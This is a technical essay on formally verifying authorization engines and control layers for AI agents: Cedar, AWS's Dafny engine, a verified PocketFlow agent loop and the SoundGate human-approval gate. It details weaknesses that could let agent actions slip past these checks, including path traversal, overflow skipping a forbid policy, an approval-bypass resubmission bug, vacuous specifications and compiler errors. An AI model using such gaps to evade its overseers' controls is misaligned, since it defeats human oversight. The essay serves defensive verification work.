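Lean can compile the model to C, so the team could have deployed the compiled model and avoided having a second version to compare. They decided against it because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and debugging would mean reading generated C. A bug in Lean's compiler could also introduce memory errors, which the safe subset of Rust prevents. Proving the Rust code correct directly wasn't practical either, because in 2024 verification tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library.

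### How the tests choose their inputs

Cedar's main test generator builds a schema first, then users and resources that fit it, and then policies and requests about them. The conditions in these policies mostly have correct types. If a generator instead picked the policy, users and request independently at random, the policy would usually mention users or attributes that don't exist, and the test would exercise little except error handling.

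Another generator takes its names from the schema but lets conditions mix types, for example by comparing a user with a number, which tests the code that handles errors. A third generates several policies without conditions to test how the authorizer combines them.

The tests run in cargo-fuzz, a tool that records which parts of the Rust code each input reaches and favours inputs that reach new parts. The team hoped this guidance would lead the mixed-type generator to well-typed conditions too, so they could drop the main generator. But the main generator still reached deeper into the code and found bugs faster, so they kept both.

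Code coverage was a poor measure of how thorough the tests were. Even when the inputs reached every line, many exercised only error handling. In a typical run, 35.5 percent of the conditions from the main generator were just "true" or "false". The team added a generator that produces expressions of every type, which cut that share to 9.7 percent.

The team runs each input through both the Lean model and the Rust code, and treats any difference in their outputs as a bug in one of them. Where the Rust code has no Lean model, the team tests properties of the Rust code alone. For example, a test prints a policy as text, parses the text, and checks that the result matches the original policy.

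In 2024 each test ran for six hours a day, long enough for coverage to stop growing or nearly stop. Käldström, a Cedar maintainer, puts the nightly run at about 12 hours in *Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing* (2026). The team also saves a reduced set of the generated inputs and reruns them as integration tests, which catches some bugs before the nightly run. Käldström credits these tests with making it feasible to write another version of the engine in Go.

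AWS releases a new version of Cedar only when the model, the proofs and the differential tests are up to date. Käldström adds that the tests must pass, and that a new feature stays experimental until it has a Lean model and both kinds of test.

### Bugs that testing found and missed

By 2024 the tests had found 21 bugs:

| Test | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Compare the Rust authorizer with the Lean model | 6 |
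| Compare the Rust validator with the Lean model | 4 |
| Print a policy and parse it again | 6 |
| Print, reformat and parse a policy | 2 |
| Run accepted policies and look for type errors | 3 |
| Feed random bytes to the parser | 0 |

Comparing the code with the model found only ten of the bugs. Four of the six authorizer bugs involved IP addresses, which policies can use to restrict where a request comes from. In one case, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in addresses but the model didn't. The address 010.0.0.1 means 8.0.0.1 if its first number is read as octal, but 10.0.0.1 if it is read as decimal. In another case, the model wrongly rejected "::", a valid address. The proofs didn't help find these bugs because none of the seven proved properties covers how to read an IP address.

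An unreleased version of Cedar could measure the length of a string, but the model and the code counted different units, such as bytes and characters. This disagreement led the developers to remove the feature, which they decided would confuse users more than it helped them.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. The proofs caught one of these, the validator that could run forever. Neither method caught the other eight:

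| Bug | Why the tests missed it |
|---|---|
| The evaluator implemented "in", which tests group membership, incorrectly | The generators didn't produce an input that triggered it |
| The evaluator accepted an invalid decimal number | A triggering input was too hard to generate |
| The parser crashed on some malformed policies | The tests don't systematically generate malformed policies |
| The parser accepted some malformed policies | The tests don't systematically generate malformed policies |
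| The schema parser accepted unknown attributes | The tests don't use malformed schemas |
| Linking a policy to a template could crash | No test covered this function |
| Some valid policies failed to convert to JSON, a common data format | No test covered this function |
| The validator checked types incorrectly in policies made from templates | No test covered this function |

The proofs missed the two evaluator bugs because the proofs cover the Lean model and the bugs were in the Rust code. The parser has no Lean model. The "in" bug is the most worrying of the eight because the rule about interns depends on that operator, and a wrong answer can turn a denial into a permission. It was also in the part of Cedar that the team had modelled, proved and tested most directly.

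### A new engine for AWS's own services

AWS controls access to its own services with an engine that serves more than 200 of them and answers over a billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how AWS replaced the previous engine, which was written in Java. After about a decade, it had become hard to change that engine and be confident that every customer's permissions would stay the same. Verification tools for Java struggled with its exceptions and mutable data, so the team spent four years writing a new engine in Dafny and compiling it to Java.

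The team had no formal specification to start from, so they reconstructed one from the old code and its documentation. They made it executable so they could compare its results with the old engine's. Random requests would have been useless because a request that matches no policy is denied immediately, so the team wrote generators by hand to produce policies and requests that usually matched. After about three person-months, the tests had revealed 13 differences between the specification and the old engine. The team also proved 52 statements about the specification, including that an explicit denial overrides any permission.

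The production code is a faster version of the specification, with a proof that the two always agree. Wildcards show why the team wanted two versions. A policy can allow files whose names match photo-*.jpg, where the star stands for any characters. The specification compares the pattern and the text from left to right. At a star there are two possibilities, either of which is enough for a match:

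- The star stands for nothing more, and the rest of the pattern matches the remaining text.
- The star absorbs one character, and the same pattern matches the text after it.

This definition is easy to check by eye, but a program that follows it literally can take exponential time because it may have to explore both possibilities at every step. The production version uses a loop whose running time grows at most with the square of the input length. It takes 220 lines of Dafny, 111 of which are there only to prove that the loop gives the same answer as the definition for every pattern and text.

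Dafny's own compiler produces Java that is slow and hard to read. Chakarov and colleagues wrote another compiler, for a subset of Dafny, that translates the code almost line for line. The engineers who ran the old engine could then review the new Java code without knowing Dafny. The new compiler has not been proved correct. The team tested it against the standard Dafny compilers on random programs and found several bugs in it. They also used a tool to check the generated Java for certain errors, such as null pointers.

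### A quadrillion comparisons with the old engine

Throughout 2023, AWS ran the new engine alongside the old one in production and compared their decisions. The comparison began with 0.1 percent of requests and expanded to all of them as mismatches became rarer. The eighth and final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, or about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024 and kept the old one running in the background for a month, then turned it off after finding no differences.

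The comparison exposed seven mismatches, all of which came from the specification. In one, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs. They reasoned that policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud, so nobody would need that precision. But the old engine kept milliseconds, and the difference changed the decision on some real requests. Other mismatches involved wildcards and the representation of Unicode text.

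The proof that the code matches the specification could not have revealed any of these errors, because the code reproduced them. They counted as errors because the old engine was the standard. Dropping milliseconds might have been sensible in a new product, but here it could change what an existing customer's policy allowed. For the same reason, the new engine would inherit any mistake in the old one that the team didn't notice. The 52 proved statements give some protection, because a mistake that contradicted one of them would have made that statement's proof fail.

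Cedar's developers had more freedom. When the code and the model gave different results, they could decide that the code was wrong, that the model was wrong, or that the feature was a bad idea. They have also changed Cedar's behaviour between releases. AWS tells customers moving from Cedar 2 to Cedar 4 that some old policies won't work, partly because of bug fixes, and that isInRange, a function for IP addresses, now behaves differently.

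Real traffic shows what customers depend on better than generated inputs do, but it is less useful for predicting what an attacker might try, because it contains only requests that someone has already sent, however many the engines have compared.

### Trust, speed and readability

Chakarov and colleagues argue that their approach gives more assurance that the code matches its specification than Cedar's does. Cedar's "in" bug supports their argument, because a proof like theirs covers every input and would have failed if the production code had contained a mistake of that kind.

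Their guarantee still depends on Dafny's verifier, the solvers it uses, and the compiler to Java, which has not been proved correct. It also depends on 1,557 lines that Dafny assumes are true, which describe how Java's standard library behaves, for example that adding one list to another appends its items. Cedar's proofs depend only on Lean's small kernel, but they cover only the model. Only tests link the model to the Rust code, and they rely on Lean's compiler to run the model correctly.

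The new AWS engine is about three times as fast as the old one, and average response time fell by 65 percent. Some of the speedup came from the rewrite itself, and the proofs made further optimisation less risky. The team could speed up a function, prove that it still matched the specification, and deploy it in the next round of comparisons. They never saw an optimisation cause a wrong decision.

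Cedar's Rust engine does more work than the Lean model, such as producing detailed diagnostics, and ordinary programmers can maintain it. Speed is not the main reason to use Rust, since the Lean authorizer took a median of 6 microseconds in the differential tests and the Rust one took 10. The Lean model is easier to read because it leaves out the extra work. It has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 lines of production Rust, although the Rust figure includes the parser.

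Anyone studying the AWS engine can read both a short specification and Java code that closely follows the Dafny source. But keeping the Dafny proofs working took a lot of work. Dafny relies on automatic solvers, and an unrelated change to the code or tools can make a solver fail on a proof that used to work. At one stage most changes broke at least one proof, and deployments slipped by up to 14 days. The team made the worst proofs more explicit, which increased the proof code in the string-handling module from 300 lines to 1,100 but reduced the number of fragile proof steps across the project from 41 to 4.

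### Checking the policies themselves

Even a correct engine will enforce a policy that its owner wrote incorrectly. Cedar's developers designed the language so that a tool can translate policies into formulas and use an SMT solver to check properties over all possible requests. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents five such analyses with proofs in Lean. Two check whether a set of policies denies every request or allows every request. The other three compare two sets, checking whether one allows every request that the other does, whether they are equivalent, and whether they never allow the same request.

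Torlak proved that the analyses are sound and complete, assuming the solver is correct. Soundness means that when an analysis reports that a property holds, no request violates that property. Completeness means that every counterexample an analysis reports is a request that could occur.

Completeness was difficult because the solver works with infinitely many users and groups, and may return an impossible arrangement, such as a group that contains itself. SymCert keeps the solver's answer for the entities the policies can refer to, removes all other group memberships, and then extracts a finite example. Torlak proved that the policies behave the same way after this repair.

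An earlier attempt in Dafny was fragile and had reached about 8,000 lines of proof for only part of Cedar. The Lean version took 158 hours of modelling and 505 hours of proof. Modelling and proving all five analyses then took one working day. AWS rewrote the analyses in Rust for production and tests the Rust version daily against the Lean one. As with the engine, differential testing links the proofs to the production code.

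These analyses can catch changes that a reviewer would misread. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Someone edits that rule to apply only to orders of more than 200 units. The extra condition makes the policy look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive.

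### Vulnerabilities around the engine

Several security advisories from 2026 concern the software that connects applications to Cedar, rather than the Rust evaluator. Two flaws in CedarJava, a library that lets Java programs use the engine, each have a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes how a record could turn into an entity on its way from Java to Rust, so the engine might treat plain data as a reference to a user or resource. OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker insert Cedar code into a policy because the library didn't escape special characters in values.

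Another bug made CedarJava compare identifiers incorrectly. Mondoo's *GHSA-4r9r-4425-74p7* notes that this didn't affect Cedar's own decisions but could produce wrong results in an application that made such comparisons itself.

An advisory from GitLab (2026) covers a Cedar add-on for Express, a popular framework for web servers. The add-on used a request's whole address, including the part after the question mark, to determine which action the request was for. Express ignores that part when it chooses which code to run, so the add-on could match a request to a different action from the one Express ran. Comparing the Rust engine with its model can't reveal this kind of bug, because both receive the request after the add-on has interpreted it.

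### Authorizing the tool calls of AI agents

In March 2026, AWS made a Cedar-based control layer generally available in AgentCore, its service for running AI agents (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway sits between an agent and its tools, and the Cedar engine checks each call before the tool runs. Once an owner attaches policies, the gateway blocks any call that the policies don't permit. It also hides from the language model any tools that the policies would always deny.

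In AWS's discount example, a policy allows bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. The engine can enforce the 50-item minimum, but it can't verify that the customer asked for that many.

Owners can describe a rule in English and let a language model write the Cedar policy. The validator then checks the policy against a schema built from the tools' descriptions, and the analysis looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. These checks would accept a refund limit of $5,000 even if the owner asked for $500. The service has also supported Guardrails, AWS's content filters, since June 2026, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock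 Guardrails* (2026). Cedar's proofs don't apply to these filters.

The spending gate is harder to express in Cedar than a limit on single refunds. Cedar policies keep no state, so a running total has to come from outside:

permit a payment when *spent* + *amount* ≤ 50,000

Another program must store *spent*, update it after each payment, and stop two requests from reading the same value at once. Cedar's proofs cover none of this, so the race Khan reproduced among sub-agents could happen here too. The total must also come from a source the agent can't write to.

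How the rule is written also determines whether an overflow denies or allows a payment. Torlak lists arithmetic overflow among the errors that Cedar detects, and the engine skips a policy that causes an error. If the sum overflows in the permit policy above, the engine skips that policy and denies the payment. But an owner might instead permit all payments and add a policy that forbids any payment when *spent* + *amount* exceeds 50,000. If that sum overflows, the engine skips the prohibition and allows the payment. The proved model behaves the same way, so differential testing would report no divergence.

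The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, so complete mediation remains the operator's job.

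## An agent framework verified in Dafny and compiled to Python

An agent framework is the program that calls the language model, reads its answer and carries out the action specified there. AWS puts its engine in a gateway outside the framework. In *Containment Verification*, published in May 2026, Moon and Varshney verify a framework itself. They chose PocketFlow, a Python framework of about 100 lines.

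PocketFlow represents an agent as a graph. Each node does one job, such as reading a file, then emits an action. The framework follows the edge labeled with that action to the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop. Moon and Varshney proved limits on what this loop can do in the outside world, and they believe theirs is the first deductive proof about an agent framework.

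### An AI that may choose any action

The proof assumes nothing about how the language model behaves. In the Dafny code, the call to the model is a method with return type Action and no body, so the proof must work for every value of that type the method could return. Researchers call this a havoc oracle. The proof still holds if an attacker hijacks the model through a planted email, if the model deliberately looks for a way around the rules, or if the model is more capable, because in each case it can only produce a sequence of the same actions.

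In PocketFlow, Action has four variants. The guarantee depends heavily on keeping such a list narrow. If one action were "run this shell command", the proof would guarantee little about what the command did. The proof also can't guarantee compliance with rules about meaning, such as a ban on lying to the user, because it covers actions and their effects but not what the model's words mean.

### The soundness theorem

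The proof relates two models of the framework. The specification describes the boundary between the agent and the world, and the operational model describes how the dispatch loop works. In both, the AI issues an action and the framework responds with an event, such as reading a file. If the framework refuses the action, the event is "no effect".

A policy *P*(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) says whether event *e* is acceptable when action *a* takes the framework from state *s* to state *s*′. Let σ and *E* be the specification's state and event, and let *P*ₛ be its policy. A relation *R* pairs states of the two models, and a relation *Q* pairs events. Moon and Varshney require three things:

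1. **Matching start states.** *R* pairs the two initial states.
2. **Matching steps.** Whenever *R*(σ, *s*) holds and the operational model takes action *a* from *s* to *s*′ with event *e*, the specification can take the same action from σ to some σ′ with some event *E*, so that *R*(σ′, *s*′) and *Q*(*E*, *e*) hold.
3. **Preserved safety.** If the specification's step satisfies *P*ₛ, the matching operational step satisfies *P*.

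This is forward simulation with an added condition on events. Without that condition, someone could define *Q* so that "no effect" in the specification matched "read the password file" in the operational model. The steps would match, but the framework would be unsafe.

The theorem is that if the specification obeys *P*ₛ for every possible sequence of actions and the three conditions hold, then every step of the operational model obeys *P*, no matter what chooses the actions.

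As in the seL4 proof, the first two conditions guarantee that every run of the operational model has a matching run of the specification, here with the same actions. The matching run obeys *P*ₛ because the specification is safe for every sequence of actions, and the last condition then implies that the operational model's run is safe too. Dafny checks this argument for PocketFlow.

### Three enforced rules

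For PocketFlow, the theorem gives three properties of every state the loop can reach:

- Every file path in the record of reads starts with the workspace's root folder.
- Every tool in the record of calls is on the allowed list.
- The step counter is no higher than its maximum.

Suppose the workspace is /work, the only allowed tool is "search" and the maximum is 20 steps. If the AI asks to read /etc/passwd, the only acceptable event is "no effect", and the record of reads stays the same. Likewise, a request for a tool called "delete" has no effect and leaves the record of tool calls the same. Both records start empty and only permitted events add to them, so by induction they never contain a forbidden entry. Once the counter reaches 20, the loop can't take another step.

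The rules can still allow harmful actions. The theorem's path rule uses a function called StartsWith. If that function compares plain text, it accepts /work/../etc/passwd, which is outside the workspace, unless other code simplifies the path first. The tool rule checks only which tool the agent calls, so it would allow a payment of any size once a payment tool was on the list. An agent could also read a customer's file in the workspace and send it out with an allowed email tool.

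The same method could express the spending gate, with *spent* in the state and the daily limit in the policy. Integers are unbounded in both Dafny and Python, so the sum couldn't overflow. The proof wouldn't prevent the race between Khan's sub-agents, because the operational model leaves out concurrency.

### From Dafny to running Python

Dafny checks that the operational model refines the specification, and that an executable program, also written in Dafny, follows the operational model. Dafny's compiler then translates that program into Python, but no proof covers this last step. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their theorem establishes safety relative to the operational model, "not relative to the running Python".

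In the generated Python, the method with no body becomes a call to a small connecting module, which gets each action from a function that the operator supplies. A parser turns the language model's raw text into an Action. None of this code is verified, but the loop applies its rules to every action it receives. If the parser reads "open notes.txt" as "open plans.txt", the mistake can lead to the wrong permitted action but not to a forbidden one. This holds only if the parser always returns a proper Action, which Python doesn't enforce by itself.

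The guarantee also assumes complete mediation, which the paper calls effect exclusivity. Any Python code in the same process can normally open a file directly, and the verified loop would neither stop nor record it. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network.

In tests on sequences that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the generated Python recorded only permitted events. These tests wouldn't reveal a file read that bypassed the record.

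The theorem applies to Dafny code that language models wrote after reading PocketFlow's source, so it guarantees nothing about the original PocketFlow.

### Specifications written by language models

An automated pipeline produced the specification, the operational model and the proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the Dafny. A model that can see the code may just restate what the code does as the safety property. To avoid this, the step that writes the safety property receives only the framework's interface and a fixed template of properties, a restriction Moon and Varshney call an information barrier.

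Each specification must also pass three checks before the final proof:

- **Resolution.** The Dafny code must parse and have consistent types, within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline strips the invariant down to a basic condition and empties the proofs of the lemmas. This version must fail. If it verifies, the specification demands too little.
- **Discrimination.** A language model puts a plausible mistake into the proof file. This version must fail too.

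The discrimination check follows IronSpec, a tool for testing specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports that IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug let an incorrect implementation pass verification.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times, with and without the barrier, on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every path through both agents passed all three checks, and Dafny verified each path in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. A run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 percent more because the models also read the source code.

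For the file-reading agent, the barrier made little difference. Specifications written without it contained a few traces of the code, such as references to source lines, but weren't empty.

### A rule that held because nothing happened

The document agent lists the documents it has read in `docs_read` and may add only documents from `allowed_docs`. The fixed template had `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools` instead of fields for documents.

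With the barrier in place, the pipeline used tool_calls to represent documents. Reading a document added an entry to tool_calls, and the specification required that entry to be in allowed_tools. The names were misleading, but the rule restricted which documents the agent could read.

Without the barrier, the model distinguished documents from tool calls. It wrote that no step ever changes `tool_calls`, so the list stayed empty. The safety condition was still "every tool call is on the allowed list", which is true of an empty list, so Dafny proved it. The specification put no limit on documents.

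All three checks passed because they changed only the proof file. They tested the invariant the proof depends on, which was sound, but not whether each safety condition ever had anything to restrict. Moon and Varshney propose another check that would require every condition to apply to at least one reachable state where the relevant list isn't empty, but they hadn't added it to the pipeline.

A blunter test would be to remove the document check from the agent and rerun the proof. The proof should still succeed in the version without the barrier, because its safety condition doesn't mention documents.

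### Other ways to detect weak specifications

Dafny programmers write what a method must achieve in "ensures" clauses. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written Dafny code includes these clauses. They reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes Dafny code that is then converted to Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple coding tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Of those, 94.7 percent had no ensures clause, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a definition in the specification. The prompt's example had no ensures clause either and relied on tests at run time, so the model may just have copied its format.

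Vempaty and colleagues propose rejecting any method whose ensures clauses don't mention the specification. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. It wrongly rejects a useful condition written out in full and accepts a named condition that is always true. It would not help with the document agent, whose theorem mentions the allowed list.

Their own system enforces the check, but 11.5 percent of its 1,080 fully verified Rust programs on one benchmark failed hidden tests, as did 14.8 percent of 1,545 on another. Specifications that miss part of the task are a likely cause, though compiler bugs or faulty tests could also be responsible.

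Silva and colleagues look for a second program that satisfies the same specification but gives a different answer. One specification, for a method that counts how many rungs to add to a ladder, required only that the result not be negative. With one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returned 462. A program that always returned 0 also passed verification.

They applied this test to a benchmark in which a language model had written specifications meant to be strong. Among files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2 percent) allowed more than one answer. A safety policy should allow many behaviours, so the useful version of the test for a policy is to search for a program that passes but does something the owner would forbid.

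Silva and colleagues also add "assert false" at the end of a proof. If Dafny can prove it, the assumptions contradict each other and the theorem covers no cases. If Dafny can't prove it, the assumptions may still contradict each other, because the solver can miss a contradiction. The document agent would pass this check because its assumptions were consistent.

### Bugs in Dafny's verifier and compiler

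The PocketFlow guarantee relies on Dafny's verifier to reject bad proofs and on its compiler to preserve the program's meaning. Neither has been proved correct. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that if the compiler silently generates wrong code, neither code review nor verification will catch it.

Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, ran about 100,000 random programs a day through Dafny for three months. They found 31 bugs, including 19 in the compilers. Another three could make the verifier accept programs it should reject, and eight made it reject correct programs.

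One compiler bug shows how a proved monitor could fail. Suppose a monitor allows a request if the set of allowed tools includes every requested tool, written *allowed* >= *requested*. With *allowed* = {search} and *requested* = {search, delete}, the monitor should refuse. The compilers translated "includes" as "is included in", so the generated program would have allowed the request, even though a proof about the Dafny source would still have been valid. All four compilers that Irfan and colleagues tested made this mistake, so comparing their outputs didn't reveal it. A mismatch between the verifier and the compiled program exposed the bug, and the team fixed it. PocketFlow's rule looks up one tool at a time, so it doesn't need this operation.

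Those tests didn't include the Python compiler, but *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* (Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) tested it along with four others. Its two tools found 24 more compiler bugs, nine of which could make a verified program crash or give wrong results. The tools also work out the correct output independently, to catch mistakes that all the compilers share.

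Five entries in their list of bugs mention the Python compiler. Two involve multisets, which are sets that can hold an item more than once, and one involves nested functions. A simple dispatch loop has little need for either. Another left a reference to an undeclared variable in the generated Python, which crashed the program. A crash in a monitor is usually safe, unless the surrounding code treats an error as permission.

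Dafny's developers had fixed four of the five bugs by the time Donaldson and colleagues published. *Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration* describes later work with Amazon's Dafny team to run such tests routinely as the compiler changes. That work found three more bugs.

AWS backed up its own unproved Dafny compiler with comparisons on live traffic. The evidence for PocketFlow's generated Python is much thinner.

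*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* presents a verified compiler that works through CakeML and supports integers, booleans, strings and arrays. PocketFlow's proof also uses custom data types for its actions and events, so using this compiler would require extending it to support them, and the result would no longer be Python.

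## An approval gate tested against its verified model

*Stop Means Stop* (Sajjad Khan, July 2026) presents SoundGate, a small Rust program that holds an AI agent's effects until a person decides on them. Agent frameworks often have their own approval step, but in the ones Khan studied, pausing for approval did not always hold effects back. SoundGate therefore runs as a separate process outside the framework. A wrapper around each tool submits the effect to the gate and carries it out only if the gate returns "release".

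In the verified version of PocketFlow, a compiler produced the running code. Khan wrote SoundGate by hand, proved theorems about a separate model of it, and tested the program against the model, much as AWS does for Cedar.

### The admission rule

SoundGate identifies each effect by a run and a key. A run is one execution of the agent. The key, such as "refund:812" for a refund on order 812, names an effect within the run and should stay the same if the framework repeats a step. Each submission also states whether the effect needs approval.

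The gate remembers which effects it has released, which ones a person has rejected, and which are waiting for a decision. When a wrapper submits an effect, the gate goes through these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled or closed the run, refuse the effect.
2. If the gate has already released the effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, refuse it.
4. If the effect needs approval, or is already waiting for it, hold it.
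5. Otherwise, release the effect and record the release.

When a person approves a held effect, the gate releases it. Cancelling a run drops everything it has waiting. Closing a finished run also deletes its records to save memory, which is safe because under rule 1 the gate refuses anything that arrives for that run later.

Khan wanted the gate to have four properties:

- It never releases an effect that needs approval before a person has approved it.
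- It never releases an effect that a person has rejected, however often the agent resubmits it.
- It releases each effect at most once. Some frameworks restart a step from the beginning after a pause, which could otherwise send a payment twice.
- It releases nothing from a run after someone cancels it, even if a leftover thread submits an effect late.

These properties cover only the names of effects, because an effect in the model has no amount or payee. If the key is just "refund:812", a person's approval doesn't fix the amount, and a faulty wrapper could pay out more than the person saw. Khan also suggests computing the key from the call's arguments, so that a different amount gives a different key. Keys can also change too easily. If the framework generates a new key whenever it repeats a step, the gate treats the repeat as a new effect, and a payment that needs no approval can go out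 twice without contradicting any theorem.

SoundGate doesn't keep a running total either, so it could not enforce the $500 daily limit by itself. It could send every payment to a person for review.

### What Khan proved about the model

Verus is a tool for proving properties of Rust code. Khan used it on an abstract model whose steps mirror the gate's code line by line, and proved the four properties for operations that happen one at a time. The proof leaves out the Rust standard library hash tables where the real gate keeps its records.

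Khan also described the gate in TLA+, a language for systems in which several things happen at once. A TLA+ specification consists of a model and the invariants it must preserve, as *Specula* (2026) explains. A program called TLC searches the model's states. It needs a limit on the size of the system, but within that limit it tries every order of events rather than a sample, according to *TraceFix* (2026).

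The invariant for SoundGate has three parts. No effect is both released and rejected, no waiting effect already has a decision, and a closed run has no records of individual effects. TLC found no violation in the final version at any of these sizes:

| Runs | Keys in each run | States |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 729 |
| 3 | 3 | 804,357 |
| 4 | 3 | 74,805,201 |

These counts follow from the rules. With two keys, an open run has 4 × 4 = 16 states, because each effect can be new, waiting, released or rejected. A cancelled run has 3 × 3 = 9, because nothing is waiting. A closed run has 2, depending on whether someone had also cancelled it. That makes 27 states for one run and 27 × 27 = 729 for two. With three keys, one run has 93 states and four runs have 93⁴ = 74,805,201. The largest search mostly combines the same 93 states in different ways, so it is less impressive than it looks. The extra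 runs add a check that activity in one run can't break the invariant in another.

Khan used TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+, to cover any number of runs and keys. TLAPS checked that every operation preserves the invariant, using the same kind of induction as the proof of the spending gate. It also checked that the four properties follow from the invariant.

None of these proofs guarantees that anyone will make a decision, so a held effect may wait forever. An operator can add a timer that rejects held effects after a deadline. This needs no new proof, because the model already allows a rejection at any time.

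### Running the model and the code side by side

Khan rewrote the steps of the Verus model as an executable program. The conformance test gives random submissions, decisions, cancellations and closures to both this program and the real gate, and compares their verdicts and records after each one.

The records matter because a wrong entry may have no visible effect until a much later operation uses it. Comparing verdicts also catches wrongful refusals, which none of the four properties rules out.

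The test used eight runs with six keys each, few enough for random operations to hit the same effect repeatedly. The model and the code never diverged across 12 million operations in 200,000 separate sequences. But by the count above, a system of this size has about 3 × 10²⁹ states, so the test could have visited only a tiny fraction of them.

For two runs with two keys each, Khan applied all 20 possible operations in each of the 729 states and compared the real gate with the model. The operations were 8 submissions (each effect with or without the need for approval), 8 decisions, 2 cancellations and 2 closures. All 14,580 transitions matched, and so did all 3.2 million sequences of five operations.

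This comes close to forward simulation, with the step condition checked by running the code, so the match extends to sequences of any length. But the result covers only two runs with two keys, and it assumes that the gate's behaviour depends only on the records the test compares. A fault in how a hash table grows, for example, might appear only with many more entries.

Both tests issue operations one by one, but the server handles several connections at once and uses a lock to let only one thread into the gate at a time. Khan checked this locking with Loom, a tool that runs Rust code under every order in which its threads can take turns. Two threads competed for the lock in three small tests, and all three passed. For example, when both threads issued a decision on the same held effect, exactly one got a release.

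### Two defects found on the way

Random testing against the invariant exposed a way around approval in an early version of the gate. When the agent submitted a refund that needed approval, the gate held it. If the agent then resubmitted the same refund marked as not needing approval, the gate released it at once but left the old entry waiting, so a later approval released the refund a second time.

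Khan fixed this by making the gate keep holding any effect already waiting, which is the second condition in rule 4. The paper's pseudocode still lacks that condition, so anyone who implements it as printed will reintroduce the unapproved release. Even the corrected gate relies on the wrapper to mark the effect correctly the first time.

TLC found the other defect. If a person approved a refund, the gate released it, and a rejection of the same refund then arrived, the gate recorded the refund as rejected even though it had already gone out. No extra money moved, but the records contradicted each other. Verus also rejected this step. The gate now refuses every decision about an effect it has already released.

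Elsewhere in the paper, Khan credits the verification work with finding a different pair of defects. In the first, a held effect could displace another run's effect with the same key, so the gate now identifies effects by run and key together. In the second, the gate performed steps in the wrong order when deleting a closed run's records.

### Planting faults to test the tests

A test suite that never fails may be unable to detect faults. One way to check is mutation testing, which plants faults in the code to see whether any test fails.

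Khan planted five faults in SoundGate. They included swapping the release and reject verdicts, reversing the duplicate check, and weakening the check for ended runs so that it refused an effect only if its run was both cancelled and closed. The exhaustive comparison caught four faults and missed the fifth, a weakened check in the code that handles decisions on held effects. That check makes no difference when operations happen one at a time, because cancelling or closing a run already drops its held effects.

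Khan reports that Loom caught this fault when a decision raced with a cancellation, which is puzzling. If each operation holds the lock from start to finish, the two can't overlap, and the result must match that of one of the two orders the exhaustive comparison covers. The Loom test shouldn't have revealed the fault either, unless it releases the lock partway through an operation.

It is uncertain how far such results carry over to real mistakes. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites a study of 357 real faults, in which 73 percent were linked to common types of planted fault and 17 percent to none. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) cites evidence that faults people plant by hand behave differently from real ones. Khan's five planted faults were all at points where the gate makes a decision, so they show little about how well the tests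 would detect faults elsewhere, such as in storage.

### What 12 million matching results establish

Let *p* be the probability that a random operation makes the model and the code diverge. If the operations are independent, the chance of seeing no divergence in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean test, set

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms:

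*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If *p* were any larger, a clean test would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore take 3/*n* as an upper limit on *p* at 95 percent confidence and call this the rule of three.

Drug researchers use it when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect. Its origin is unknown, but it has appeared in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 300 patients has the side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

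For SoundGate, *n* is 12 million, so the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one divergence in 4 million operations. Lowering it to one in a billion would take 3 billion operations without a divergence. An approach that needs fewer operations is to make each failure more likely to show up, which *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) calls an essential skill for building reliable software. Khan's small set of keys does this for any fault that involves using the same effect twice.

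Khan's figure is generous because it treats every operation as an independent trial. Each operation acts on records that earlier ones left, and a sequence averages 60 operations. It seems safer to count the 200,000 sequences as the trials, which gives a limit of 3/200,000, or about one diverging sequence in 67,000.

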